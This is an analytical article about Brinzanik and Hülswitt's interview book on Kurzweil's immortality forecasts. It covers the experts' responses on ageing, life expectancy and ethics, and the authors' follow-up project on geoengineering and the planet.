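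In their Spiegel Online essay of August 2010, Brinzanik and Hülswitt explain that Kurzweil extends his argument from computers to bodies because he believes biology and medicine had become information sciences by the time researchers sequenced human DNA. If so, progress in medicine should speed up exponentially too. He concludes that AI will soon surpass human intelligence in every field, that people will merge with intelligent technology, and that in principle they will no longer have to die. The essay describes him as an avowed supporter of transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology.

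Kurzweil divides the way to endless life into three "bridges":

1. People use what doctors already know to stay healthy. In January 2008 he thought that even members of his own generation could still be in good shape fifteen years later.
2. Biotechnology then lets them reprogramme the chemistry of their bodies, which keeps them alive for longer still.
3. Finally, nanotechnology and tiny robots inside the body enable them to live forever.

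For this to work, nobody has to know today how to stop ageing, but medicine has to advance fast enough that each bridge is ready before the previous one fails. Each year a person lives uses up one of the years she had left, so medicine would eventually have to add at least one year to her remaining life every year.

The reading device is weak evidence for that. It shows that Kurzweil once predicted the size, power and price of electronic parts four years ahead, but cheaper computing does not establish whether a robot can repair an ageing cell. Brinzanik and Hülswitt compare him to a picture puzzle that keeps flipping between seriousness and fantasy. They add that his ideas had not earned him a reputation as a madman in the United States, where he held many honorary doctorates and had recently founded the Singularity University with support from Google and NASA.

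### What the scientists answered

According to the essay, the scientists all thought that eternal life on earth was unlikely and that mind uploading, the proposed transfer of a person's consciousness to a computer, was impossible. Brinzanik and Hülswitt do not report what the scientists thought of Kurzweil's claim that AI would surpass people in every field, although they had interviewed the AI researcher Luc Steels.

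David Gems, who studies the biology of ageing, told them that modern evolutionary theory regards death from old age as a by-product of evolution that has no function, like male nipples. He thought a drug to slow ageing and lengthen healthy life would probably arrive before too long. Researchers had already changed genes to make worms live ten times as long, flies 80 to 100 percent longer and mice up to 50 percent longer.

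The gains are smaller in animals that are more like us. Even the full 50 percent gain would extend an average human life from 80 years to 120, slightly below the record of 122. That would change medicine and society enormously, but it is far short of living for centuries.

According to the essay, average life expectancy in developed countries had already risen by 2.5 years per decade, or six hours a day, for 160 years without any such drug. That adds up to 40 years, which accounts for the whole rise from about 40 to about 80.

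Six hours is a quarter of what Kurzweil's bridges would eventually require. Even this comparison is too favorable to him, because part of the historical rise came from fewer children dying, which does not help a man of 60 live longer. The rise also stayed linear through the introduction of vaccines, antibiotics and heart surgery, so faster science does not automatically bring faster gains in lifespan. Kurzweil could reply that biology became an information science only recently, so the past trend is a poor guide to the next one. He may be right, but then the historical record cannot support his forecast either.

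The demographer James Vaupel expected most children born around 2010 to live past 100. If the trend continued, average life expectancy would reach 100 in 2090, when those children would be 80. His forecast sounds like Kurzweil's but assumes much less. Vaupel too thought it possible to slow ageing, but he did not include any future success at this in his calculation.

He was also relaxed about overpopulation. He thought the world's population was unlikely to rise above nine or ten billion, and that people would then worry about its decline. According to the essay, he said that most people already lived in countries where deaths outnumbered births. This cannot be right for 2010, when births outnumbered deaths in both China and India. He probably meant countries where couples have too few children to replace themselves.

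### Whether a longer life would be a good one

The philosopher Aaron Ben-Ze'ev did not expect long lives to be boring if people stayed healthy and filled them with complex activities. He also expected love to make a comeback, because people might spend a short life with a partner they do not really love, but hardly a very long one.

Others were more doubtful. The ethicist Bert Gordijn considered relieving suffering a basic principle of ethics, but warned that technology was becoming more human, and people more like artefacts, much faster than law and public debate could follow. The novelist Hans-Ulrich Treichel thought immortals would lack the gnawing fear that makes art necessary, and that their art would be mere decoration. The Jesuit Friedhelm Mennekes warned against reducing people to their physical functions, and thought religion would still have a purpose among immortals because the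 biblical idea of life extends beyond this life.

Suhrkamp quotes three of the speakers on whether they would want to live for 400 years. Gordijn was not interested, while the artist Daan Roosegaarde replied, "Plug me in, baby!" Treichel said yes, but checked that he would still be able to die. His answer fits his view of art, since someone who will die after 400 years still has something to fear.

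Treichel's position is close to what Hülswitt had told Kurzweil about fear of death as a driving force of storytelling. But Treichel also predicted that art would lose its importance without death, a prediction Hülswitt does not make in the foreword.

### Hülswitt's own view

Brinzanik and Hülswitt each sign their own part of the foreword to their book, so readers can tell their views apart. Hülswitt describes his feelings more than his opinions. At first, the prospect of a radical departure from our biological make-up left him somewhere between dismayed and distraught. Then, during the conversation with the chemist Jean-Marie Lehn, he thought that this departure might be like moving out of one's parents' house, feeling relieved and seeing the world open up.

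Lehn may have prompted the thought, since Brinzanik reports him as saying that it is in the nature of human beings to change, but the comparison with leaving home is Hülswitt's own. It makes the change seem ordinary, even healthy, because most people leave home and few regret it. The comparison is less reassuring when one considers that a young woman who moves out keeps her body and her memories and can come back to visit, while someone who replaces large parts of her biology might have no way back. It is also not obvious that she would be the same person afterwards. Hülswitt says only that the comparison shot through his head, and he does not build an argument on it.

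His new calm applied only to the human body. The horror came back more strongly than before when he thought about the subject that would have to come next, the deliberate reshaping of the earth through geoengineering and synthetic biology. Geoengineering means large-scale intervention in the climate or other planetary systems, and synthetic biology means building organisms with properties that do not occur in nature.

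Hülswitt does commit himself on one question, which Mennekes had raised, about how a more complex individual in a more complex world can arrive at a more complex morality. He calls this probably our greatest task as inhabitants of the planet and writes, admitting to some pathos, that human destiny will probably depend on how people deal with it. This makes the decisive problem ethical rather than scientific, but it gives little guidance on whether anyone should take a drug against ageing.

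Brinzanik's concerns were more political. He asked how people could use their growing control over human nature to extend their self-determination, and how they could avoid turning themselves into instruments. He wanted a broad public discussion without exaggerated fear, baseless euphoria or too much ignorance. He did not describe a change of heart like Hülswitt's.

### The missing verdict

Hülswitt did not judge the forecasts, partly because his attitude was changing. He and Brinzanik also wanted to find out which of Kurzweil's claims were serious and which were science fiction, and hasty judgement would have got in the way. Even at the end he found it hard to take a final position, and he doubted that one would help, since the book was meant to raise questions.

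This was a sensible way to conduct the interviews. Lehn or Gems would probably have explained less to an interviewer who had already made up his mind, and a novelist has no special authority on whether a drug can slow ageing. The people best placed to answer the scientific question also answered it fairly clearly.

It works less well for the ethical questions, on which nobody has that kind of authority. After two years of listening to all fourteen speakers, Hülswitt was well placed to say where Gordijn's warning outweighed Ben-Ze'ev's optimism, even if he changed his mind later. He also did not apply the rule consistently. He withheld his opinion on longer life after fourteen conversations, but reported his horror at geoengineering before starting the conversations about it. He may have grown calmer because he understood more, or because he had spent so much time with people who liked their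 work.

The three gaps Hülswitt admits also affect the findings. In their essay, he and Brinzanik attribute the long rise in life expectancy partly to growing wealth, but the book leaves out economics. The figure of six hours a day applies only to developed countries, and the person who lived to 122 was a woman, though no woman speaks in the book. Hülswitt thought follow-up projects should correct all three gaps.

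### A shared worry about alienation

The end of the Spiegel Online essay is darker than Hülswitt's half of the foreword. Both men signed the essay, so they share the worry, and nothing in the text shows who had it first.

Brinzanik and Hülswitt begin with the Nobel laureate Elias Canetti, who considered death the greatest injustice and imagined a life of 200 or 300 years as incomparably fuller than ours. They then ask whether refitting people with technology might start a vicious circle. People who become more like artefacts may grow estranged from the things and living beings around them, and so from themselves. Estrangement makes it harder to achieve inner fulfilment, which Brinzanik and Hülswitt consider necessary for dying in peace. People who lack it have to pile up more years, power and money to improve their chances of finding it, which makes the estrangement worse.

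The last part of the circle is believable because many people already postpone what matters to them while they accumulate money. The first part is weaker, because Brinzanik and Hülswitt offer no evidence that technology in the body estranges people from the world, and a hearing aid usually does the opposite. They also say that Roosegaarde's installations show how a technological environment can make new and authentic experience possible. The argument works better as a warning about why people might want more time than as an objection to having it. Brinzanik and Hülswitt pose it as a question and do not say that people should stop trying to live longer.

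### Reception and the forecasts since

Independent reviews of the book are hard to find. Suhrkamp printed praise from interviewees, including the stem cell researcher Hans Schöler, who called it fascinating and "very accessible", and the biologist Peter Gruss, who liked that it encourages readers to think about "the meaning (if any) of death". Halverson does not include the book among the four works she chose to represent Hülswitt's writing.

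The subject continues to attract interest. In *Das ist sozusagen ein Bug in der Evolution* ("That is a bug in evolution, so to speak"), Stieler (2025) interviewed the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger for a magazine special on longevity. Metzinger called immortality technology a hype that returns every two or three years and cited Kurzweil's books as an early example. He described the link with AI as "co-branding", in which companies market the technology together with a promise of salvation.

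Hülswitt attributed the wish to live forever only partly to gullibility. In his account, the brain constantly predicts its own continued existence and uses the body to make the prediction come true, so knowing that one must die threatens the whole system. This is an interpretation of why people want immortality and why others sell it, and it does not show whether a drug could slow ageing.

Some of the forecasts have held up better than others. Brinzanik and Hülswitt expected that within a few years a laboratory could sequence a human genome in a day for 1,000 dollars, and the price did fall to about that level. AI has also come much closer to what Kurzweil predicted than medicine has. But nobody has lived past 122, and cheap sequencing has not stopped people ageing. This is roughly what one would expect if Kurzweil was right about information technology but wrong to treat the body as a form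 of it.

The fifteen years he allowed for the first bridge ended in January 2023. That period was a weak test, because many people his age are healthy without taking 200 pills a day. Vaupel's forecast will take longer to check, because children born in 2010 won't turn 100 until 2110.

### From the body to the planet

Hülswitt went on to the subject that horrified him. He and Brinzanik planned a second volume of interviews, *Werden wir die Erde retten?* ("Will we save the earth?"), and a series of public events. The Federal Cultural Foundation, the German public body behind the events, says on its page *Will We Save the Earth?* that the filmmaker Gunther Kreis made an interactive film to go with the book, as he had for the first.

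The book was probably published, but this is not certain. Suhrkamp's *Will We Save The Earth?* (2011), a page for foreign publishers, gives the year as 2011 and the length as 200 pages. In its flyer for the events, the foundation (Kulturstiftung des Bundes) announced a book of about 300 pages for spring 2012. It later stated that Suhrkamp had released the book in 2012. The 2011 entry may record an earlier plan, since publishers often offer foreign rights before a book is finished.

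The planned interviews partly corrected the faults of the first book. The Kulturstiftung des Bundes' *Liste der Interviewpartner* lists fourteen speakers, including two women, the computer scientist Carla Gomes and the earth system researcher Sybil Seitzinger. It also includes the ecological economist Tim Jackson, who tried to separate the idea of prosperity from material consumption. However, all fourteen worked in Europe or the United States, so the people most exposed to global inequality still had no speaker of their own.

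Hülswitt and Brinzanik also chose people close to the technologies Hülswitt feared. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen had made proposals for geoengineering, Seitzinger called for research on it, and George Church was a pioneer of synthetic biology. Gomes worked on a less dramatic use of AI than the one Kurzweil imagined. She helped found a field that uses computers to balance ecological, economic and social needs.

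The flyer lists seven evenings in seven German cities, from December 2011 to June 2012. The opening event in Hamburg, with the philosopher Peter Sloterdijk and the climate adviser Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, was about whether geoengineering should be a "Plan B" for the climate. Later evenings dealt with energy, transport, endangered species, synthetic biology, cities and prosperity. The last of these, in Munich, covered poverty and the economic growth of developing countries, so the events addressed two gaps in the first book.

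Each evening, two experts talked on stage, and the audience used laser pointers to choose among filmed statements, as in a Korsakow film. People could also contribute their thoughts. The organisers called this a self-organising democratic discussion, which somewhat overstated the audience's control, since the organisers had chosen the experts and Kreis had made the clips. But being able to speak gave the audience more influence than voting alone would have.

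Suhrkamp described the forecasts of scarcity and climate change as together the greatest catastrophe story of the time, based on data and scientific models. This is again the idea of real fiction, applied to the planet instead of the mortal individual. The foundation added that the story was still unresolved.

Hülswitt's other work on technology from these years is more about form. Halverson reads the essay "Mesokosmos" and the video project *REVOLUTION* (2014) as examples of storytelling across media, not as statements about where technology should go. *REVOLUTION*, whose subtitle means "the knowledge show on digital society", came out eight years before ChatGPT, so it cannot show what Hülswitt thinks of today's AI systems.
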